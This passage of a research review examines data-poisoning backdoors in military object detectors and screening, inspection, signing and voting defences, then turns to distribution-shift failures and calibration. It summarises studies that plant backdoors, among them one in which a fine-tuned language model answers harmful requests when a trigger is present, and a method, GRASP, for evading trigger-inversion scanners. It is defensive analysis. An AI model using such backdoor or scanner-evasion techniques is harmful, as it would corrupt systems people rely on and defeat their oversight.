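The detector's architecture made a large difference too. When Dunnett and colleagues extended BadDet's approach to hide objects of any class, it hid 97% of them from the DINO detector but only 35% and 40% from the other two. They reached 97–98% on all three by also changing the training procedure to penalize the detector for being confident about the true class of an object that carried the trigger. This requires an attacker who controls the training, such as the publisher of a pretrained model or the owner of the computers. Dunnett and colleagues consider poisoning unreliable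 against detectors when the attacker can only slip altered data into a dataset, even at poisoning rates of up to 100%.

### The TNO experiment on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tried BadDet on MilCivVeh, their small dataset of cars, trucks and tanks. They chose global mislabelling, in which a patch in the top-left corner is meant to make the detector label every vehicle in the image a "military truck". They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across, in images of 320 by 320 pixels. They tested each size with 30% and 40% of the training images poisoned, and also with 20% for YOLOv10. They then measured F1 on clean test images and the attack success rate on test images with the patch.

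| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, nine patch sizes | Clean F1, nine patch sizes | Most successful run: attack success / clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% | 28.9% / 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% | 52.2% / 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% | 10.0% / 87.9% |
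| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% | 39.4% / 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% | 49.5% / 69.1% |

No setting came close to meeting both of the attacker's conditions. The attack with the highest success rate, 52.2%, lowered YOLOv3's clean F1 by almost 23 points, which any developer with a correctly labelled test set would notice. At a 20% poisoning rate, YOLOv10 lost only 3 to 7 points, which a careless developer might accept, but the attack worked at most one time in ten. Chan and colleagues had reached success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% with the same goal on YOLOv3, at a 30% poisoning rate.

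Even the modest success rates may overstate what the patch did. Liezenga and colleagues noticed that the poisoned detectors also mislabelled many vehicles as trucks in clean images, often at a similar or higher rate than in images with the patch. If a detector labels 25% of cars and tanks as trucks both with and without the patch, the attack success rate is 25% even though the patch has had no effect. Subtracting the error rate on clean images from the rate on patched ones would isolate the patch's effect, but the published results table gives only overall F1 for the clean images.

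The researchers suspect that the false labels alone caused most of the damage. A detector trained on hundreds of tanks and cars labelled "truck" may learn that trucks sometimes look like tanks. The erratic effect of patch size fits this explanation. With YOLOv10 at 30%, the smallest patch gave by far the highest success rate, which is hard to explain if the detector was learning to recognise the patch.

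The figures behind the table also hint that clean F1 and attack success rate both mainly reflect how badly the false labels confused the detector. In each group of nine runs, the run with the best clean F1 had one of the three lowest attack success rates. This isn't proof, because a stronger backdoor might also reduce accuracy more. The 52.2% run also doesn't fit the pattern, since its clean F1 was the second-best in its group.

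Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to BadDet but that poisoning attacks on detectors are currently "underdeveloped". Their claim of vulnerability seems too strong, given their own doubts about the patch. The experiment shows that mislabelling a large share of a small dataset harms the detector, which is serious in itself, but it is weak evidence that anyone could plant a usable backdoor this way. It doesn't rule out backdoors either, because most of the images show vehicles from the ground and the researchers tested only one of BadDet's four goals. They also worry that the subtler clean-label methods that work on classifiers may one day work on detectors with far less poisoned data.

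### Does poison work by count or by share?

All these rates are shares of the training set. If an attack's success depends on that share, an army can dilute the poison by adding clean images, and a large archive is safe from all but the best-placed attackers. An attacker would have to change 1.5 million images to alter 30% of Ukraine's 5 million frames. But if a fixed number of bad images is enough, adding clean images doesn't help, and a larger archive gives an attacker more places to hide the bad ones.

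For language models, the best evidence suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the researchers trained the larger ones on far more text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in that text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that these models process.

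The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. A plausible reason the extra clean text didn't prevent the attack is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to ignore it.

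Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to what military developers do. They taught the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. However, the backdoors were simple, further clean training slowly weakened at least one of them, and the researchers did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

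TNO's results look like a contradiction. The attack was weak, even though 30% of a set of 1,456 images would be about 437 images, well over 250. (The true number is somewhat lower, because Liezenga and colleagues kept some images for validation and testing.) The detector also went through the training set 30 times, so it had many chances to learn from each poisoned image.

Poisoned documents and poisoned images can't be compared one for one, because a document contains many more false training examples. The model has to predict each of the hundreds of gibberish tokens in a poisoned document, and each prediction trains it towards the behavior the attacker wants. An image with two vehicles provides only two false labels. The tasks also differ. After the trigger, a language model can produce random tokens regardless of the rest of the text, whereas TNO's detector had to locate each vehicle,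 name it correctly in clean images, and change the name when a semi-transparent square appeared in a far corner.

The two kinds of poison also differ in how much damage they do by themselves. At 0.00016%, poisoned text is too rare to affect a model's general ability, but at 30%, false labels make up a large part of what the detector learns and may mask any effect of the patch. Souly and colleagues also found that models needed more poisoned examples when these were packed densely into the same training steps. They suspect that the number of steps containing poison matters more than the amount in each. If detectors behave the same way, many of TNO's 437 images may have added little to the attack.

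TNO's experiment couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the dataset, because going from 20% to 40% in a dataset of fixed size doubles both. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned images constant and add clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text. Chan, Liezenga, Dunnett and their respective colleagues all varied the poisoning rate within fixed datasets.

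Chan and colleagues used the same poisoning rates on MS COCO and the much smaller VOC2007, so the COCO detectors saw many times more poisoned images. Mislabelling nevertheless worked less often on COCO, which the researchers attribute to its many small objects. The number of poisoned images therefore can't be the only factor. Low poisoning rates can still do harm. When Chan and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the images to hide sheep, the detector missed 37% of them, compared with about 5% for an unpoisoned detector.

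A detector trained on a small dataset can also acquire a strong backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned a set of roughly 2,500 traffic-sign images at BadDet's usual rate of 30%, or at most about 750 images. YOLOv5, a relative of TNO's detectors, then gave the attacker's label to 97% of the signs with a trigger and the true label to 3%. In an appendix, however, they describe BadDet as effective on this detector only above 50% poisoning. In the 30% test, the trigger was on the sign itself and changed only that sign's label. TNO's patch had to change the labels of vehicles elsewhere in the picture, so the attack's goal may explain TNO's weak results better than the number of images does.

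The strongest evidence for low-rate poisoning of detectors comes from a Chinese study, *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Its trigger was an arrangement of objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The researchers found 1,779 such images among 118,287 from MS COCO (1.5%) and changed only the labels, either renaming the person "stop sign" or deleting the person's box. They then fine-tuned pretrained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 detectors on the resulting dataset. The detectors' mAP on clean images fell by less than one point. In videos the researchers filmed, the backdoor worked in more than 95% of the relevant frames on average.

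Those figures are less reliable than they look, because the 17,100 frames come from only nine videos with a few people and umbrellas, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The trigger is also imprecise. In one video, YOLOv8 mistook the person for a stop sign in 11% of the frames where the umbrella was outside the intended position. Still, the attack appears to meet both of the attacker's conditions at a twentieth of TNO's 30%, which casts doubt on the view that data poisoning alone can't reliably corrupt a detector.

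It is unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset. Zhao and colleagues found that success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%, or about 1,065 images, more than twice TNO's 437. The LAION-400M attack by Carlini and colleagues used a similar number, 1,000. Successful attacks on very different datasets have repeatedly used hundreds or low thousands of poisoned images. This suggests that the number may matter more than the share, but the triggers, goals and models differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence. Until someone tests a fixed number of poisoned images in datasets of different sizes, an army would be unwise to rely on the size of its archive for protection.

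The umbrella attack would suit a malicious labeller, who can change labels but not pictures. However, Zhao and colleagues appear to have relabelled every image that met their condition, whereas an insider on a large team would see only some of them. The correct labels on the rest would contradict the false ones, and the researchers did not test how many correct labels it would take to stop the backdoor from working.

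## Can poisoning be found before a model is fielded?

If a large archive can't be trusted to dilute poisoned data, an army has to find it or keep it out. Developers can screen the images before training, inspect the detector afterwards, or seal the data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Each method catches some attacks, but an attacker who knows which checks the army runs can often design an attack to evade them.

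### Screening the images

Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for poisoned images by examining how a network responds to its own training data. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, runs every image labelled "truck" through it, and records the output of one of its last layers as a list of numbers for each image. Most images of real trucks produce similar lists. Images of tanks with a trigger and a false "truck" label tend to produce lists that differ from those of real trucks in a similar way, because the network had to learn the trigger to fit the false labels.

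The spectral method finds the direction $v$ in which the lists vary most around their average $\bar h$, and scores each image by how far it lies along that direction:

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

The developer deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. Activation clustering instead sorts the lists of activations into two groups, and a small, clearly separate group suggests poison.

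Both methods can mistake normal variation for tampering, since trucks photographed in snow may also form a small, separate group. Researchers also designed both methods for classifiers, not object detectors. A developer could adapt them to a detector by comparing labelled boxes instead of whole images, but if a labeller deleted the boxes around some tanks, those tanks would have no boxes to compare.

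Liezenga and colleagues wanted a screen that needs only the images, so that it works with whichever detector an army plans to train. Their method, AutoDetect, relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but makes large errors on a garish patch. The method has four steps:

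1. Train the autoencoder on photographs from MS COCO.
2. Run a small set of clean images from the collection under suspicion through it (99 images for MilCivVeh), and measure the error at every pixel.
3. Slide a window of 25 by 25 pixels, called a slice, across these images, average the error inside it at each position, and fit a normal distribution to the averages.
4. For each suspect image, find the slice with the largest average error, and flag the image if that error lies above a chosen percentile of the distribution. The researchers suggest the 95th or higher.

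The test of AutoDetect mixed all the test images from three datasets with a poisoned copy of each, made by blending in a colourful patch at a random position. The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect screen gives 1.

| Method | MS COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
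|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where every product looks nearly the same. Three other methods from that field did no better than guessing on MS COCO. Liezenga and colleagues adapted PAD, a tool for locating and removing patches, to score whole images. TRACE scored closest to AutoDetect, but it needs access to the trained detector, and Liezenga and colleagues copied its scores from its developers' paper instead of running it. AutoDetect's small lead over TRACE therefore does not come from a like-for-like comparison.

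AutoDetect also scored higher because the patch was exactly as wide as the window. When the researchers kept the 25-pixel window on MS COCO and shrank the patch to 20 pixels, AUROC fell to 0.802. At 15 pixels it was 0.527, hardly better than guessing. Larger patches were much less of a problem. A defender who doesn't know the patch size could use a smaller window, but even a 10-pixel window reached only 0.632 on 10-pixel patches. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that such small patches may be too weak to poison a detector. Their attack experiment can't confirm or rule this out, because it is unclear whether patches of any size had an effect.

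A more serious limit is that AutoDetect ignores the labels. It can't find tanks relabeled as "truck", or the umbrella attack by Zhao and colleagues, who changed only the labels. A real panel on a tank's roof would probably go undetected too, because it looks like an ordinary part of the scene. The AutoDetect researchers tested only patches that they had added digitally, and they did not check whether a detector trained on the screened data was free of the backdoor.

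### When poison is rare

In TNO's test, half the images carried a patch. In practice, poisoned images may be thousands of times rarer. This doesn't affect AUROC, which compares one poisoned image with one clean one, but it makes a big difference to how useful the screen would be. On VOC2007, AutoDetect sorted 95% of the images correctly. Because the test set was evenly split, the share of poisoned images it missed and the share of clean images it wrongly flagged add up to about 10%.

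Suppose an archive has 1,000,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned, and a screen catches 90% of poisoned images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones:

$$0.90\times 250=225,\qquad 0.05\times 999{,}750\approx 49{,}988,\qquad \frac{225}{225+49{,}988}\approx 0.45\%$$

The screen flags about 50,200 images, and only one in 223 of them is poisoned. If half the archive were poisoned, about 95% of the images it flagged would be poisoned. At the lower poisoning rate, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.02% for even half of the flagged images to be poisoned.

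The screen is still worth running, because a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each flagged image would need about 140 hours, a feasible amount of work for an army. But the review only helps if the reviewer can recognise the poison, which is easy when it is a chequered square and may be impossible in a clean-label attack.

The developers could also delete all the flagged images without looking at them, which would remove 5% of the clean data and leave 25 poisoned images. That may be too few for a backdoor, since 100 poisoned documents were too few in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, but nobody has established the minimum for detectors. The deleted clean images would probably include a disproportionate share of unfamiliar things, such as a new type of camouflage, because an autoencoder is likely to make its largest errors on them, and the detector needs those examples.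 An attacker can also download a published screening method and keep only the poisoned images that pass it.

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies, recommends running such screens before every round of training. It also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if these are few. This second recommendation looks doubtful after the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which extra clean text gave little protection. If the same is true of object detectors, adding clean images mostly increases the number that the screen flags by mistake.

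### Inspecting the finished detector

An army that buys a detector or downloads a pretrained model may have no training data to screen. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, for this situation. The standards institute NIST kept hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell the two apart.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. One, weight analysis, searches the network's weights for statistical oddities without running any images through it. It is fast, but it works best on small models and with a reference collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. Its performance drops on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are statistically too faint.

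The second approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, does this for classifiers. For each class $t$, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model $F$ answer $t$ whatever the image shows:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ marks which pixels the patch covers, and $\Delta$ gives their colours. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model's answer for the stamped image is far from $t$, and the last term penalises large patches. A big enough patch can change any model's answer to $t$. If the model labels every image "car" or "tank" only when the patch covers a quarter of the image, but a 20-pixel square is enough to make it label every image "truck", the inspectors have good reason to suspect a backdoor with "truck" as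 its target.

This search is far larger for object detectors because it must also cover which object the trigger affects and where in the picture the trigger belongs. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in its first round on object detection, but existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built ODSCAN, which needs a few hundred seconds per model. It first picks out the class pairs an attacker is most likely to have linked, then concentrates on the boxes whose labels are closest to flipping. On 594 detectors, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN reached an average accuracy of 94%, against 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

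This is the best evidence that anyone can find a backdoor in a finished detector, though the results are self-reported. About half the detectors in the test had backdoors. If only one in 100 did, a scanner that was right 94% of the time on both clean and backdoored detectors would raise about six false alarms for each backdoor it found, though six suspect models are much easier to deal with than 50,000 suspect images.

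Some false alarms come from the accidental triggers that Fields described, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. ODSCAN reports patches that fooled clean detectors more than half the time, while the triggers it reconstructed from backdoored detectors often worked only 50–70% of the time. Because success rates alone couldn't separate clean detectors from backdoored ones, ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in individual boxes. An army may not mind these false alarms much, because an enemy could exploit a natural trojan just as it would a planted one. A natural trojan is therefore worth finding, although it isn't evidence about the supplier's honesty.

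A scanner that works on known backdoors may fail on new ones. In the programme's early image-classification rounds, one team's software did well on the models it was built for and poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Scanners were also very sensitive to details that an attacker can choose, such as the learning rate used to train the model.

Weaker backdoors can also be harder to find. Scanners from four teams separated clean and backdoored language models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, some of these scanners did much worse, and the worst performed close to chance. In an earlier round with different language models, weaker triggers hardly affected the scores. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on object detectors. It would matter there because a trigger that hides a tank in half the frames may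 be enough to protect its crew.

Inspectors also have to look for the right type of trigger. ODSCAN assumes the trigger is a patch, because an attacker can stick one on a real object. The umbrella attack instead used an arrangement of ordinary objects. Some evidence suggests that inversion can recover ordinary objects. For a public competition, one TrojAI team reconstructed an image classifier's triggers and used a generative model to make them easier to recognise. People then had to pick each trigger from eight options. They recognised a fork 85% of the time and a sandwich 88%, but an apple only 3%. None of the competition's triggers depended on how two objects were arranged.

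Another TrojAI team showed how an attacker could evade inversion, which searches for a trigger by following the slope of the model's response. The team's attack, GRASP, changes that slope so that the search misses the trigger while the backdoor keeps working.

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved scientific problem. Some methods come close on image classifiers, and one of them, FeatureRE, cut the attack success rate to 0.26% while keeping the models accurate on clean images. But Reese and colleagues warn that a repaired model may still contain part of the backdoor. An army that has the training data and a second source for the pretrained model would do better to discard the suspect detector and train a new one.

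### Signing the data

Screening and inspection are ways to find damage after it has happened, whereas signing is meant to make tampering visible. A developer computes a hash of a dataset and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed this dataset and that nobody has changed it since.

NSA and its partners want whoever collects the data to sign the original files, and anyone who revises them to sign the revision. If someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the result should go into the database as a new entry with a note of the change. The database should be an append-only ledger, so users can add records but not rewrite old ones. Before each training run, the developers should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, they should stop and audit the whole database. An insider who hid tampering in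 the scripts that resize images, as Hershkovitz fears, would leave a record under his own name.

These measures prove that the data have not changed since a particular person signed them, but not that the data were trustworthy when signed. If a labeller calls a tank a truck and signs the file, the false label carries a valid signature. The staged tank with a panel on its roof would also pass every check, and the first two malicious Ultralytics packages had valid signatures. Content credentials are signed notes on origin and editing that a camera or program can attach to a picture, and the agencies acknowledge that these alone cannot show whether the content is "true".

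The agencies suggest asking outside suppliers of data and models for a formal certificate that their products are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate would not cover a backdoor that nobody has discovered. The agencies also expect model developers to filter out malicious data, but they consider it impractical to prescribe how, and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

Signatures are more useful once someone has found a problem. If a reviewer discovers 50 false labels and one person signed them all, the army can remove everything that person labelled and retrain the model. If the archive has no record of who signed each label, every label in it is suspect. It is unclear how many armies and contractors keep such records. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review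 the guidance but does not require them to follow it.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could plant backdoors that, in theory, no feasible inspection would find. The paper's first construction works for any model. The developer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid one. An inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is infeasible even with extensive testing if the signature scheme is secure.

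The second construction evades detection even by an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random-feature models, which are simple models whose first layer is a set of fixed random numbers, so training adjusts only what comes after it. The developer uses the prescribed data and training program but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones.

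Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions, but their two constructions establish less than that for a military detector. The second proof doesn't cover networks such as YOLO, which adjust all their layers in training. The first construction doesn't prevent an inspector with full access to the model from finding the hidden check. An enemy in the field would also have to get an exact digital signature through a moving camera and image compression, which is probably much harder than sticking a patch on a hull.

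In both constructions the attacker trains the model, as a dishonest contractor could. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an outsider who slips bad images into a dataset can't achieve the same secrecy. Let $V$ be the rule that decides which inputs contain the trigger. Kaneko assumes that the attacker can reach the model only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples installs $V$ in the model, then the training procedure has learned $V$ from them, and a defender with as many correctly marked examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If $V$ is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, poisoning can't install it.

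This result is reassuring about what is possible in principle, but it doesn't give an army a test to run before fielding. The defender needs examples marked as triggered or normal, and an army with a poisoned archive doesn't know which of its images are the attacker's. Kaneko says his result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who tune the pixels of the training images to a secret key, and his experiments covered only language models.

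### Voting as a guarantee

Certified defences don't try to find the poison. They limit how much damage a given number of bad images can do, whatever those images look like. The developer divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every new image. A poisoned image is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. In the worst case that model moves its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then $p$ poisoned images cannot change the result as long as

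$$2p<n_1-n_2$$

The same archive of 1,000,000 images can be divided among 1,000 models, each trained on its own share. If 800 models vote "tank" and 100 vote "truck", the gap is 700 votes, and 349 or fewer poisoned images could not have changed the answer. This guarantee covers the 250 poisoned images in the earlier example, including those that no screen would catch. The guarantee differs for each answer, so if a blurred image of a tank splits the vote 450 to 400, that answer is guaranteed against only 24 poisoned images.

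Each model learns from 1,000 images instead of a million, so it usually makes more mistakes. Splitting the data into fewer parts makes each model more accurate but leaves fewer votes, which weakens the guarantee. The method is impractical for a small military dataset, because dividing MilCivVeh's 1,456 images among 100 models would leave each with about 15. A small drone also could not run 1,000 networks at once. NSA and its partners recommend combining several models so that poison affects only some of them, but they give no figures for the protection or the drawbacks.

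Voting was developed for classifiers and is harder to apply to detectors, because the developer must first match the boxes that different models draw around the same object. Video also causes difficulty. A minute of footage of one staged vehicle can supply more than a thousand frames, and if the developer divides them at random among the parts of the training data, they could reach most of the models. Keeping all the frames from one flight in the same part would solve this, and the guarantee would then be measured in corrupted flights instead of corrupted images.

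The guarantee also assumes that the models share nothing an attacker could have tampered with. Because each model has only 1,000 images to train on, developers would be tempted to start all of them from the same pretrained model. If that model has a backdoor, all 1,000 votes may be wrong at once.

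## Why do recognisers fail when nobody attacks them?

Models trained on the same signed, correctly labelled images can all miss the same tank if it looks unlike any tank in those images. Testing them on images set aside from the same archive won't reveal the problem, because the test images have the same gaps.

Let $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ stand for how often each kind of image $x$ occurs with each label $y$ in the training set, and $P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$ for the same thing in the field. A test score is a fair forecast only while the two roughly match. Distribution shift means that they don't:

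$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

War changes nearly everything that goes into $x$. A detector trained on images from low-flying drones may rely on a tank's road wheels, which are hidden when the camera looks straight down. A thermal camera records heat instead of colour, so a parked tank looks different from one that has just been driven. Snow covers the ground and part of the hull. An explosion can remove the turret, which may be the feature that best distinguished tanks from other tracked vehicles.

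*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Maven's algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. "Success rate" could mean several things here, so the size of the drop is more informative than either figure.

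### Recognising the field instead of the tank

People look much the same in the Philippines as in Afghanistan, so the drop suggests that the models had partly learned the background. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that a model relies on something that predicts the label in the training images but isn't part of the object. The best-documented case comes from MSTAR, the standard set of radar images of military vehicles. Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on it by exploiting clutter, the radar term for the ground around the target. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the clutter alone, and it identified the vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

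In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) repeated the test with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128-pixel image, then trained and tested the network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. In a second test, he kept a square around the vehicle and blanked out the rest. To see whether newer data solved the problem, he ran both tests on ATRNet-STAR, a much larger collection that shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes.

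| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network could identify almost three-quarters of the MSTAR vehicles from the background alone. In new scenes, it was more accurate when the image showed only the vehicle than when it included the background. Even then it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so the background explains only part of the failure.

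Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that all the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the radar echo. The contrast between vehicle and ground differs from class to class, and the differences are much the same in the training and test images, so a network can use the contrast as a clue to the vehicle's class in both.

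Li and colleagues measured how much eight networks depended on background clutter. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter (the surrounding grass), and calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the average amount that adding the region raises the network's score for the correct class, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total, depending on the network. Choosing the network with the highest test accuracy would have meant choosing the one that relied most on clutter, at 50%.

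MSTAR models have this fault to different degrees. The tensor network that Scharf and colleagues trained on the untouched images relied mostly on the vehicle. Shaya's vehicle-only result also shows that the vehicle contains enough information for a near-perfect score. But a network trained on whole images may not use that information. When Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter only at test time, the accuracy of a classifier trained on whole images fell from 98% to 33%.

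Shaya found that pretraining on radar images gave little advantage over pretraining on ordinary photographs. On whole images, SARATR-X, which other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better than the photograph-trained ConvNeXt on MSTAR and barely better on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR, about six points above ConvNeXt, so it had learned more about the ground. It reached only 16.8% in new scenes. Shaya puts little weight on which network did better there, because the official benchmark reports the opposite order, but both did poorly. His work is a single-author preprint with one training recipe per network, though his MSTAR result fits two decades of earlier findings.

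### Steeper angles and incomplete archives

MSTAR's standard test also barely varies the viewing angle. It trains on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and tests on images from 15 degrees. ATRNet-STAR covers angles from 15 to 60 degrees, and Shaya used it to measure how larger changes affect accuracy. He gave the network 230 images of each vehicle type in every run, so that only the angles varied. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

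Adding a second viewing angle to the training data didn't by itself improve recognition. A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees identified 71.0% of the vehicles seen from 45 degrees. When Shaya took half the training images from 15 degrees instead, the figure fell to 63.9%, because fewer images came from 30 degrees, the more useful angle. More images at every angle might change this result, but Shaya didn't test that.

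A real archive is likely to have many images of common vehicles from every side and only a few of a rare one. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of all 40 types from 15 degrees, but of only 30 types from 60 degrees. Adding the 60-degree images of those 30 types made the network worse at recognising the other ten from that angle, and the share it identified correctly fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. It misidentified 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30, probably because it had learned that anything seen from 60 degrees must be one of them.

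An army could miss this kind of error, because the network scored 69% on the 30 complete types at that angle and users might conclude that it worked there. A rival's new vehicle, photographed only at a parade, might then appear on the screen as a familiar one. Shaya suggests a simple precaution. Because the angle of every radar image is known, software can refer the image to an analyst whenever the archive has nothing from a similar angle.

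### Confidence and calibration

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test in which an experimental program gave wrong answers with high confidence (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence scores implied a 90% success rate. He blamed the training data.

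The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so nobody can tell from Simpson's account how much the angle contributed, though the example is often told as a change of angle alone. Military Times describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", whereas Defense One reported a test of an experimental program. Simpson did not say how many images were used. The case is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but it can't reliably show how often.

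A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence score $c$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$$

Of all the boxes with a score of 0.9, nine in ten should be right. To measure the departure from this, researchers sort a model's $n$ answers into groups with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

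If the Air Force program gave 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.90, a user would expect 90 to be correct, but only 25 would be. Because the answers share the same confidence, they form one group, and the calibration error is $|0.25-0.90|=0.65$, where 0 is perfect. If the scores varied around an average of 0.90, the error would be at least as large. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove few of the wrong answers, and an operator who acted on every answer above 0.8 would be wrong about three times in four.

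Developers can correct a badly calibrated model by rescaling its confidence scores to match its accuracy on labelled images. A correction fitted to the near-vertical images would have turned 0.90 into something like 0.25, and the operator would have known not to trust the program. But a correction fitted to the oblique images would probably have left the scores almost unchanged, because the program had performed well under those original conditions. The army needs labelled images from the new conditions to discover that the scores are wrong there, and with those images it could also retrain the model.

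Calibration also covers only the boxes that a detector draws. A missile that it overlooks has no confidence score.

### Maven's accuracy figures

The most quoted figures for a fielded system come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' account of the data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's rate dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

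OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how a program at an army base in North Carolina scanned satellite images in 2020 and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps checked the suggestion before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Such a check can catch a car mislabelled as a tank, but it won't find a tank the program missed unless the soldiers also search the whole image.

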